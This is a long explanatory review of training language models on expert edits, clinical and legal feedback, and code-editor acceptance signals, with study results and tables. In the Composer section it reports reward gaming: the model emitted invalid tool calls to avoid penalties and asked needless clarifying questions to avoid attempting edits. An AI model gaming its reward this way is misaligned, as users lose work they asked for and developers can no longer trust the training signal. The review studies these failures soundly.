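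No one appears to have published a language model trained on real readers' quiz results, although an obscure or unpublished example may exist. Cost is one likely reason. At 100 quizzes per preference pair, a dataset the size of Scarlatos and colleagues' 9,662 pairs would need almost a million quizzes. Fitting a reward model would be cheaper, since fifty readers for each of 500 texts would supply 25,000 quiz results. Its scores would still be predictions of comprehension, but they would be based on real readers' results.

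## Training on experts' edits and judgements

An experienced medical editor can often tell where a text will confuse patients without testing it on them. If such judgements are good enough, specialists could supply training labels far more cheaply than outcome tests can. Experiments with expert labels concern the second of the three properties, who judges, but most also change the domain of the texts, and hardly any measure an outcome.

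### Writers' edits as preference pairs

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on skilled writers' edits. Their dataset, LAMP, contains 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction that language models drafted and writers from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes then improved. Each edited paragraph counts as better than its draft, and both have a quality score from 1 to 10. In one pair, the editor cut a clause that likened the rain to the narrator's heartbeat, along with much else, and the score rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

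A thousand of these pairs were used for training. Each pair supplied four examples: the two paragraphs together in both orders, with the edited one as the right answer, and each paragraph alone with its score. The best reward model was a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. It did better than several reward models built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

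Chakrabarty and colleagues tested it against general-purpose language models and a Skywork reward model trained for general use, on 4,729 comparisons from five sources. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each model picked the preferred text.

| Test set | Source of the label | Writers' edits | o3 | Skywork | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Published author assumed better than a model's imitation | 99.8 | 67.7 | 90.3 | 7.5 |
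| Art or Artifice | Experts' rankings of stories | 80.6 | 85.4 | 68.1 | 56.2 |
| LAMP test set | Professional writers' rankings | 72.6 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 37.8 |
| Style Mimic | Award-winning author assumed better than an MFA student's imitation | 67.3 | 67.5 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, creative writing | Public votes | 51.0 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 55.4 |
| Average | | 74.3 | 64.3 | 60.5 | 40.9 |

GPT-4o's score of 7.5% means it nearly always chose a language model's imitation over the original by an author such as Alice Munro or Annie Ernaux. Training on a thousand pairs from skilled writers was enough to correct this preference.

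However, the 10-point lead over OpenAI's o3 comes entirely from two of the five sets. One is the LAMP test set, which comes from the same project as the training data. The other is Synthetic Mirror, where telling human from machine text is enough for a perfect score, which the commercial AI detector Pangram achieved. The reward model may have learned partly to detect machine text too, because the unedited machine text was always the worse paragraph in its training pairs. On the remaining three sets, o3 did about as well or better, though its lead on Art or Artifice is based on only 72 distinct pairs.

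Detecting AI text can't fully explain the reward model's accuracy. The detector Pangram scored only 56.5% on the LAMP test set and 47.3% on Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts, and the reward model scored well above it on both. The reward model also beat Skywork by 33 points on Style Mimic. Skywork is the study's closest match to a baseline trained on generic preference data, but the two models differ in both the domain and the judges behind their training data, as well as in architecture and amount of data.

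On the Arena votes, the reward model did no better than chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that crowd judgements are noisier. That is surely part of the reason, but o3 couldn't have reached 59.6% if the votes were pure noise, so they have some pattern that a model trained on professional edits didn't learn.

### Experts rank the reward model's choices

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model to select revisions. They had GPT-4o and Llama write 100 drafts of literary fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. For each draft, a version of the model that wrote it, fine-tuned on the writers' edits, produced 20 revisions. They discarded any revision that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers, recruited through the mailing lists of leading MFA programmes, then ranked the draft, a random remaining revision and the highest-scoring revision. Three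 writers ranked each set.

The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the draft 2.26. In 66% of comparisons, the writers preferred the text that the reward model scored higher. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores differed by at most half a point, compared with 80% when the gap exceeded 3 points. A developer could therefore use the size of the gap to decide which of the reward model's choices to trust.

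The reward model's selection ranked first in all three genres, most clearly in fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the weaker results in the other two genres to the training data, which consisted mostly of fiction paragraphs. The first-place result in marketing copy is mildly encouraging, because the training data included none.

The random revisions had already passed the reward model's filter, so the gap between 1.58 and 2.09 probably understates how much its scores helped. More importantly, the team did not test Skywork or o3 on choosing from the same 20 revisions. The rankings show that scores learned from writers' edits are useful to writers, but not whether generic scores would have done as well. The team also did not train a language model to maximise the reward. Picking the best of 20 revisions optimises far less strongly against a reward model than RLHF does, so overoptimization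 had little chance to appear.

### The value of an edit without an expert

An edit contains more information than a choice between two answers, whether or not an expert makes it. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) tested this with non-specialist annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Each annotator read two answers from Llama-3.1-8B about a news story, an encyclopedia page or another long document, marked the passages they liked and disliked, gave reasons, and chose the better answer. Llama then rewrote its answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time.

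The researchers trained one Llama model on 277 pairs from ordinary choices between answers, and another on 277 pairs of original answers and full rewrites. Four people compared the resulting models' answers. The first model received an Elo rating of 1465 and the second 1612, which implies that the second would win about 70% of direct comparisons. Using every intermediate step as a pair raised the rating to 1634, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Marking the passages took annotators only 9% longer than choosing between the answers.

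The rewrite runs began with a round of supervised fine-tuning that the other run lacked, but that round alone did not raise the rating above the original model's. So it seems that part of what Chakrabarty and colleagues gained from skilled writers could have come from the form of the label rather than the writers' skill. Someone would have to collect amateurs' edits of the same paragraphs to separate the two effects.

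### Clinicians' edits and replies

An ideal experiment would train one copy of a model on specialists' labels and another on generic labels for the same texts. Recent work in medicine and law approximates this, often using a language model instead of specialists.

Hospitals already produce many expert edits, because clinicians correct AI-drafted notes before signing them. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 patient encounters recorded by a commercial note-writing product. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition that the model's input did not support. These additions may well be true, since a physician who notices that a patient is short of breath will record it even if nobody mentions it aloud. But a model trained to produce the edited note from the same input can only learn to make up such details.

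Real edits of this kind are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 simulate them for their training experiment. The model revised drafts of hospital discharge summaries to match the content and style of summaries that clinicians had written for the same patients, so the facts it added came from clinicians. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of the simulated edits and found all of them reasonable.

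The team fine-tuned three small open models on about 5,150 edited summaries each. Training on the raw edits made the summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patient's records. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a score for matching clinical terms rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while an automatic rating of accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. Undoing the unsupported edits before training kept most of the gain in similarity and largely prevented the loss of accuracy. Eight nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they judged the untrained model better grounded than the one trained on raw edits. In nine, they judged the model trained on filtered edits at least as well grounded as the untrained one. Because the baseline was an untrained model, the experiment shows how to clean edits but not whether training on them works better than training on generic preferences.

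Filtering can't remove every problem with using clinical edits as training data. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists used AI drafts to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Much of their editing adapted accurate but generic drafts to local practice and their patients' expectations, and a model for another hospital should not learn those changes. The study also found signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, so a sentence left unedited isn't necessarily correct.

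In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three general-purpose or medical models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the replies clinicians sent in 144,000 exchanges with patients at an American hospital. A separate fine-tuned model then compared the models' drafts with replies that four clinicians had written to 300 other messages. Its content score, from 0 to 1, combines how much of the draft appears in the clinician's reply with how much of the reply the draft covers.

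Fine-tuning raised this score from 0.10 to 0.14, a small gain for so much data. The share of the draft that matched the clinician's reply rose from 7% to 15%, but the share of the reply that the draft covered fell from 26% to 16%. The models may have learned to write briefly as much as they learned medicine, since the clinicians' replies averaged 53 words. The researchers also tried DPO, using pairs in which **language-model agents, not clinicians, improved the replies**. DPO also scored 0.14 on these messages. On a second, partly synthetic set, it scored 0.20, compared with 0.18 for fine-tuning.

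### Legal preferences without lawyers' choices

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Annotators with legal expertise wrote the marking criteria and checked every label. Claude Opus 4.7, with no legal fine-tuning, picked the better answer 86.9% of the time, more often than any specialised reward model tested.

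Huang and colleagues then trained their own judges on 39,000 legal pairs. **GPT-5.2 supplied these labels**, scoring answers against a reference answer. Several of the results involve the same base model, Qwen3-8B:

| Judge built on Qwen3-8B | Accuracy on legal pairs |
|---|---|
| Prompted, no further training | 75.7% |
| Scorer trained on legal pairs | 73.0% |
| Reasoning judge trained on legal pairs | 79.0% |
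| Skywork-Reward-V2, a scorer trained on general preferences | 78.1% |
| Prompted, with the reference answer in its input | 82.3% |

The second and fourth rows nearly isolate the effect of domain match, because both judges are scorers and neither learned from lawyers' choices. The scorer trained on general preferences was 5 points more accurate. The comparison is uneven, since the Skywork team had about a thousand times as many pairs to draw on, but it shows that a modest set of in-domain labels can produce a less accurate scorer than a very large generic set. Results also depended on the base model. With the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, a scorer given the same legal training reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for the prompted model.

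The last row matters most for a developer with a limited budget. Showing an untrained judge the right answer helped more than training a judge on 39,000 pairs. As with the product table in the television shop, what looks like poor judgement is often a lack of information. But a client's actual problem, unlike an exam question about sentencing, seldom has a reference answer.

*LexReward* (2026) also builds its legal preference pairs without asking lawyers to choose between answers. Five models answer each question, the answers are scored against a rubric, and those with different scores are paired. Such labels reflect expertise only to the extent that the rubric does.

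The designs of the three main studies outside creative writing differ as follows.

| Study | Source of the training labels | Amount | Baseline | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | GPT-5.5 imitating clinicians' edits | About 5,150 summaries per model | Same models, untrained | Automatic scores; 8 nurse practitioners on 10 patients |
| Seegmiller and colleagues | Clinicians' replies; language-model agents for DPO | 144,000 exchanges for fine-tuning | Same models, prompted | A model comparing drafts with clinicians' replies |
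| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 with reference answers | 39,000 pairs | Prompted models and generic reward models | Labels checked by legal annotators |

None of them trains on choices or edits that specialists made for the purpose and compares the result with training on generic preferences.

### Why DPO learns little from a rewrite

Even a perfect expert rewrite can be poor training data for DPO, because it is usually off-policy, meaning that the model would never have produced it.

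Suppose a model assigns a log probability of −100 to its own summary and −400 to a physician's thorough rewrite. DPO scores each text by how much its log probability has changed since training began. If training raises the rewrite to −360 and leaves the original alone, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is $0.1 \times 40 = 4$. The strength of the next update is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018. The loss on this pair is now close to zero, and the pair has almost stopped affecting the model. But the rewrite is still $e^{260}$ times less probable than the original, so the model will go on writing as before.

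In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) make this argument for models that describe images. They go further and say that DPO can never learn a strictly off-policy answer, because the penalty for drifting from the starting model would be infinite. The penalty is actually large but finite, since language models give every text some probability. But their measurements support the practical point that DPO struggles to learn such answers. On 200 heavily revised answers, ordinary DPO hardly changed the probability of the revised text.

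To fix this, they first fine-tune the model to imitate the corrected answers, then use the result as both the starting model and the reference model for DPO. The corrections are then much closer to what the model would write, and DPO can work on the remaining difference. They tested this on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 with 4,800 examples. GPT-4V acted as the expert, making minimal corrections to the models' descriptions. The table shows the percentage of descriptions on the AMBER benchmark that mentioned something not in the image.

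| Training | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| DPO without prior fine-tuning | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning on corrections only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |

DPO without the first step still helped, presumably because the rejected answers were the model's own, so training could make those errors less likely. Combining the steps roughly halved the error rate again. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers also became more cautious, mentioning 47.9% of the objects in the images instead of 51.6%.

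These are vision-language models, and the loss included terms that make the model attend to the image, so the size of the gain may not carry over to text. The order of the training steps probably does carry over. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, studied machine translation, where editors routinely correct a system's output. They used the corrected translation as the chosen text and the original as the rejected one, and they also got their best results by fine-tuning on the corrections before preference training.

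Old corrections are harder to use, because neither the original translation nor its correction comes from the model being trained. *StalePO* (2026) tunes GPT-OSS 120B on edited translations from much older systems, with 24,000 segments in Hindi and 10,000 in Turkish. It adds a translation sampled from GPT-OSS itself to each pair as an anchor.

### Learning the expert's style instead of the correction

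When an expert's text and the model's differ in length and tone as well as in content, a model can lower its DPO loss by learning the tone. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues observed this in models that answer questions about medical images (*Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, 2026). Reference answers tend to be short and structured, while the models' answers are wordier. After DPO with references as the chosen answers, the model matched their length and more often ranked the chosen answer in a training pair above the rejected one, but its medical accuracy did not improve.

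Some medical datasets make it easy for a reward model to learn who wrote an answer rather than whether the advice is sound. In *PrivMedChat* (2026), the chosen answer is a physician's real reply, and the rejected one comes from a small Llama model instructed to behave like a non-expert. A reward model could separate the two by vocabulary alone. The risk is the same as in the Olmo pairs, where authorship determined the label and the trained model became more sycophantic.

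Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues instead start from the model's own answer and change only the words that make it medically right or wrong, for example replacing "left" with "right" for the location of a shadow on a lung. Training then rewards only the changed words. On two models, their method beat ordinary DPO by about 5 points on an average of seven medical measures. The minimal edits can't be credited with the whole gain, because the method also trains on images with the relevant lesion blurred out and uses a different penalty for drift. Still, the result suggests asking experts to change as little of a draft as they can, even if they would rather rewrite it.

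Experts can also give feedback without writing anything. *MentalHospital* (2026) shows clinicians five candidate evaluations of a psychiatric encounter and builds DPO pairs from them. Another option is to train a reward model, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did. The reward model only has to identify the better paragraph, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the language model was to write that paragraph.

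### When experts supply the labels and judge the result

The writers who ranked the reward model's choices came from the same kind of MFA programme as the writers whose edits had trained it. Their agreement with the model on new texts is evidence that it learned something general about that profession's taste, but not that other readers would enjoy its choices more. The model's roughly chance-level result on Arena votes gives some reason to doubt that they would.

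A later step in the same study is more clearly circular. Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained the reward model after adding 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each with an assigned score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each with 7.5. They then used it to compare award-winning authors with language models from early 2025. Given short prompts, the language models had median scores between 4.8 and 6.6, compared with 8.9 for the authors, and the researchers concluded that the models were poor writers without good content to work from. That may be true, but the reward model had been trained on examples in which award-winning authors always got full marks and unedited machine text always lost, so it was bound to favour the authors to some extent.

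This problem occurred with the discharge summaries. Training on raw edits clearly improved their overlap with what clinicians wrote, but the models had also started to invent things, which showed up only when the summaries were checked against the patients' records. It didn't show up in the overlap scores, even though Jeong and colleagues had removed unsupported details from the reference summaries before computing the overlap.

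Agreement with experts is a good target when the goal is their approval. If a hospital wants its clinicians to spend less time on messages, a draft that they send unchanged meets that goal, provided they read it properly. Improving the patient's health is a different goal, and it needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the clinician's opinion.

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes a way to check clinicians' preferences against patient outcomes. A clinical system recommends an action, and when a clinician overrides it, the clinician's alternative becomes the chosen half of a preference pair. The system gives more weight to clinicians with higher estimated capability and adds the patient's outcome to the record once it is known. For each type of override, developers can then check how often the preferred action led to a better result. Like the hindsight ratings in the shopping experiment,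 this check is only partial, because no one finds out how the patient would have done on the rejected recommendation.

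## Production records of accepted and rejected code suggestions

Code editors are the largest source of acceptance signals. As a programmer types, the editor shows a proposed continuation in grey. The programmer accepts it by pressing a key, usually Tab, or rejects it by typing something else, and the editor logs the choice. One such editor, Cursor, sends its suggestion model over 400 million requests a day. Even if only a small share of them lead to a visible suggestion, programmers accept or reject more suggestions than any team of annotators could label.

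These records all come from the target task and the person doing the work. They differ mainly in the third property, how much of the result the programmer has seen when the log records a label. A keystroke comes within seconds, but it takes longer to find out whether an edit survives. None of the companies compared its model with one trained on generic preference data, so their figures can't isolate the effect of domain match or of who judges.

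### Turning a keystroke into a reward

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trained its suggestion model, Tab, in 2025 on programmers' choices to accept or reject suggestions. It focuses on when to suggest nothing, because an unwanted suggestion interrupts the programmer. Cursor trained Tab itself to withhold unwanted suggestions, whereas GitHub's rival tool Copilot used a separate filter in 2022. A small model computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

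In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive exactly when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will show suggestions above that threshold and withhold the rest. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has −0.15. To set any other threshold $\tau$, the reward is $1-\tau$ for an acceptance and $-\tau$ for a rejection. The model only has to learn when to show a suggestion, without ever stating its estimate of $p$.

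Training uses a policy gradient, which makes well-rewarded actions more probable:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the programmer's code and $a$ is what the model does, including showing nothing. The formula holds only for on-policy data, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect data from it before computing the next update. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

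Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If users had accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 253 of the new model's 790, and rejections would fall from 750 to 537. The improvement therefore consists almost entirely of fewer interruptions, which is useful but doesn't show that Tab became better at writing code. Cursor did not report absolute acceptance rates or whether programmers finished their work sooner.

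### How likely should acceptance be?

Cursor's 25% is an illustration, but the best threshold follows from how programmers spend their time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked it out. Showing a suggestion costs the time to wait for it and check it. If the programmer accepts, they save the difference between writing the code themselves and correcting the suggestion. A suggestion therefore saves time on average only if the chance of acceptance exceeds

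$$P^* = \frac{\text{checking time} + \text{waiting time}}{\text{writing time} - \text{correcting time}}$$

A suggestion that appears instantly might take 3 seconds to check. If the code would take 20 seconds to write and the suggestion 8 seconds to correct, the threshold is 3/(20 − 8), or 25%. For a fragment that would take 5 seconds to write and 1 second to correct, it is 3/(5 − 1), or 75%. Short suggestions should therefore face a much higher threshold, because they save so little time.

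Mozannar and colleagues could not estimate these times well enough to use them. Their best model of checking time explained only 13% of its variation, so they relied on the chance of acceptance alone. They trained a filter on the records of 535 Microsoft programmers, who had seen about 169,000 suggestions from the 2022 version of Copilot, and tested it on past data. At one setting, the filter would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, 91.3% of which programmers had rejected.

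The filter would have raised the acceptance rate sharply, but it would also have hidden suggestions that programmers wanted. Programmers had accepted 22.5 of every 100 suggestions. The filter would have hidden 52.9 of every 100, including 4.6 that they had accepted. That leaves 17.9 acceptances among 47.1 suggestions, a rate of 38%. (Mozannar and colleagues give 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate, but their formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances.) A product team that looked only at the rate would see a large improvement, even though the filter had removed a fifth of the accepted suggestions and improved none of the others.

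### Why rewarding acceptance can favour fragments

Mozannar and colleagues also considered using acceptance to decide which suggestion to show, and found a worse problem, a bias toward short suggestions. Suppose a model can write a seven-line function, and each line independently has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants. The whole function then has a $0.9^7$, or 48%, chance of being right. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the expected reward is 0.23 for the full function and 0.65 for the first line alone. A model trained on this reward would offer the function one line at a time, and the programmer would have to check seven suggestions instead of one.

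To test this, they trained a model to predict acceptance from the existing code and the suggestion. They then took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, with a median length of seven lines, and cut each off after every possible token. The complete solution should score highest. With only the problem description as context, the highest-scoring cut was equally likely to fall anywhere in the solution. When the context also included the first few lines of code, the highest-scoring cut fell in the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems. For at least 40, it came right after the first token, which might be just the word "return".

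The experiment supports the argument but has two limitations. Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions in 2022, so the predictor may have seen few long ones that programmers accepted. The researchers also ranked only existing code and did not train a language model on the reward.

Giving more credit for longer suggestions is an obvious remedy. If the simplified reward were multiplied by the number of lines, the seven-line function would score 1.6 and the first line would still score 0.65. Cursor's real reward accounts for a suggestion's size and for Tab's ability to jump to another place in the code and suggest more there, but Jackson and colleagues don't give the formula. Too much credit for length would reward padding.

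### How much acceptance depends on the programmer

In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 66,239 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company over six months. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted more in the past, or if more had been accepted in the same project. They were also more likely to accept one that came after a longer gap, perhaps because frequent suggestions break people's concentration. The suggestion's length and its similarity to the preceding code made no appreciable difference.

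Jiang and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict acceptance from 12 features, none of which described the suggestion itself. On a dataset with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, it was right 92.2% of the time. One of the most useful features was the editor version, since developers on older versions accepted suggestions more often. The company attributes this to its model having been trained on older code, which made it less suited to newer software.

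The suggestion itself mattered more in the Microsoft data. The best model of Mozannar and colleagues ranked an accepted suggestion above a rejected one about 80% of the time, but only 63% of the time without information about the suggestion. The studies may disagree partly because they used different features. Jiang and colleagues measured length and similarity, which reveal little about whether code is correct, whereas the Microsoft model also used Copilot's confidence in the suggestion and a numerical representation of its content.

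Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing when a suggestion appears, which the logs don't record. In a smaller study, 21 programmers watched their own sessions afterwards and labelled what they had been doing at each suggestion, such as thinking or checking. A model predicted acceptance with 83.6% accuracy using those labels and 61.9% without them.

Whether a programmer accepts a code suggestion depends partly on how lenient that programmer is. A model trained on acceptances can therefore raise its reward by learning which programmers to show suggestions to, without learning to write better code. Preference pairs largely avoid this problem, because a lenient judge and a harsh one can still prefer the same answer.

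### Composer and the edits that persist

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Developers train such models mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so they also train Composer on live use. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, they collect billions of tokens of interactions, convert users' responses into rewards, update the model, test it for regressions and release it.

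In a comparison that gave different users different versions, this training changed Composer 1.5 as follows.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that persist in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

An edit that stays in the code is better evidence than a keystroke, because the user has had time to run the code and undo the edit. However, the figures come from Cursor itself, which doesn't report the starting rates, the number of users, a margin of error or how long an edit has to last. Faster responses could also explain part of the fall in messages expressing dissatisfaction. Cursor has since released later versions, including the one described in *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

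During training, Composer found two ways to game the reward. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands it uses to open files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task. A real attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6, while an invalid call avoids the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

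The second way was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Some requests are ambiguous and deserve a question, but the reward never penalised unnecessary questions, and the share of responses with an edit fell steeply. Engineers noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, though Cursor doesn't explain how.

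Both problems come from giving a reward of 0 for doing nothing, which is also what makes Tab work. Tab makes suggestions without being asked, so 0 is the right reward when it shows nothing. When a user has requested a change, doing nothing is a failure, but a reward of 0 makes it a safe choice.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users are trying to get work done and will object. This is plausible for broken code, but the reward did not penalize the needless questions, which were found only through a separate measurement. As Composer takes on longer tasks, the company expects feedback to become rarer but clearer, since users will be judging a finished result.

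### Training on the code that users keep

When a programmer rejects a suggestion, the code they go on to write shows what the model should have written, which the rejection alone does not. Writers' and clinicians' edits provide similar information for prose. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Tencent's code-completion model on this final code.

Suppose a programmer starts a function that averages a list of scores, and the tool suggests dividing the sum by the number of scores. The programmer accepts the suggestion, then adds a line to handle an empty list, because dividing by zero would crash the program. An acceptance log records the suggestion as a success, while Echo records the finished version, including the added line, and uses it as the training target.

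To collect these targets, the system records the code just before and just after the cursor when it makes a suggestion. It tracks the gap between the two until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, then extracts the code in the gap. By then the gap may hold far more code than one suggestion should, so a language model cuts it down to the next logical step. Another check removes faulty code, passwords and examples where it is unclear whether the tool should have made a suggestion. The completion model then learns to imitate the result through supervised fine-tuning, without a reward.

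The team also reduced the number of very short completions, such as closing brackets, which should counteract the bias towards fragments. They included about one empty target for every ten with code, to teach the model when to suggest nothing. With too many empty targets, the model became overcautious.

Dong and colleagues compared the main model, trained on 50,000 examples, with a version trained on static data, which did not come from users' sessions. "AI-written share" is the proportion of code in a session that the model wrote.

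| Users | Measure | Static data | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud developers | Acceptance rate | 25.7% | 35.7% |
| Tencent Cloud developers | AI-written share | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| External users | Acceptance rate | 25.0% | 37.6% |
| External users | AI-written share | 36.1% | 40.6% |

The acceptance rate rose by 10 percentage points among Tencent's developers and by more among outsiders, so the gain did not come only from the model learning the habits of the people whose code it was trained on. But the AI-written share of code rose much less. Among Tencent's developers, the acceptance rate grew by 39% in relative terms and the AI-written share by 9%. If they wrote about as much code as before, the new model must have suggested roughly a fifth less code in total, through fewer suggestions, shorter ones or both. As with Tab, the acceptance rate probably rose partly because the model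 suggested less.

The 10-point gain also built up over five months in which the team kept revising its filters and data mix, guided partly by live tests of acceptance. It can't be credited to the users' final code alone, because it also reflects those revisions, including some tuning towards the measure itself. The fragments that Mozannar and colleagues' predictor ranked higher are a good reason to doubt Dong and colleagues' claim that their production metrics are "un-gamifiable".

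Final code also has weaknesses as a training target. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a quick workaround the programmer means to replace. It may also depend on something the model can't see, such as a function in another file or a decision made in a meeting. Training on such code could teach the model to guess, as training on clinicians' raw edits taught models to invent details about patients.

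### When tests and maintainers disagree

A programmer who keeps suggested code may be the only person who ever reads it. In a shared project, a proposed change (a pull request) usually has to pass automated tests and then satisfy a maintainer, who decides what becomes part of the project. The tests provide an outcome signal and the maintainer provides an expert judgement. Both come from the target task, but they often disagree.

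METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 pull requests by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The pull requests were solutions to issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects that judges solutions by tests alone. Nearly all of them had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know who had written each one. They also reviewed 47 solutions by people that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them.

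METR used that 68% as the standard, so a model whose solutions the maintainers approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower with maintainers than with the tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed. They objected to some for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not properly solve the problem, faults the tests had missed. The tests rarely rejected valid work. When maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 issues, they found this error in only one.

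This study keeps the code fixed and changes only the label, so domain match does not affect the result. But the labels differ in two ways at once, since the tests measure what the code does, while the maintainer is an expert who mostly predicts how it will affect the project. An earlier comparison by METR (2025), which covered 18 tasks and a single model and used its staff as reviewers, also found that test scores can overstate how useful the work is.

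METR does not present the gap as a limit on what models can do. The models had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a pull request after feedback, and better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without the usual automated checks, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. All five models are now more than a year old, so the gap may have changed.

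The result means that a model rewarded for passing tests can still write code that its users would reject. Human review of every attempt would be far too slow for reinforcement learning, but maintainers can write down in advance what they would check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Cognition built its FrontierCode benchmark this way. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some of their criteria are blockers, which would stop a maintainer from accepting the change, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

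Ordinary tests cover only some of these criteria. The grader also runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code. They should fail there, since a test that passes hasn't detected the problem. Another check rejects changes to unrelated files. A language model grades readability and style against the maintainer's written instructions. To find loopholes, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution.

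In one task, the model has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, so a behavioural test would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there, and the maintainer had made this a blocker.

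Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria than the previous version. It puts more weight on requirements that a careful programmer would infer, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the report mentions only one place. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. The score includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of the model's work that maintainers would accept. The grade is a prediction of what a maintainer would decide, since no maintainer reviews the individual solutions.

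Maintainers' past decisions can't serve as correct answers without checking. When Cognition audited its tasks, it often found subtle flaws in the solutions that projects had adopted, and the reference solution now differs from the original in 80% of tasks. In one case, an automated audit found a security vulnerability in code that a project had accepted.

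## Field experiments with clicks and emoji reactions

One programmer decides whether a code suggestion counts as a success, and that programmer may be lenient or harsh. Thousands of people label a Facebook advertisement by clicking on it or scrolling past. Companies that run advertisements and chatbots can also give different models to randomly chosen users and measure the effect of using their behaviour as a training signal. However, most of these tests measure the same behaviour that the developer trained on, and people can click on a text or react warmly to it without benefiting from it.

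### Training on click rates

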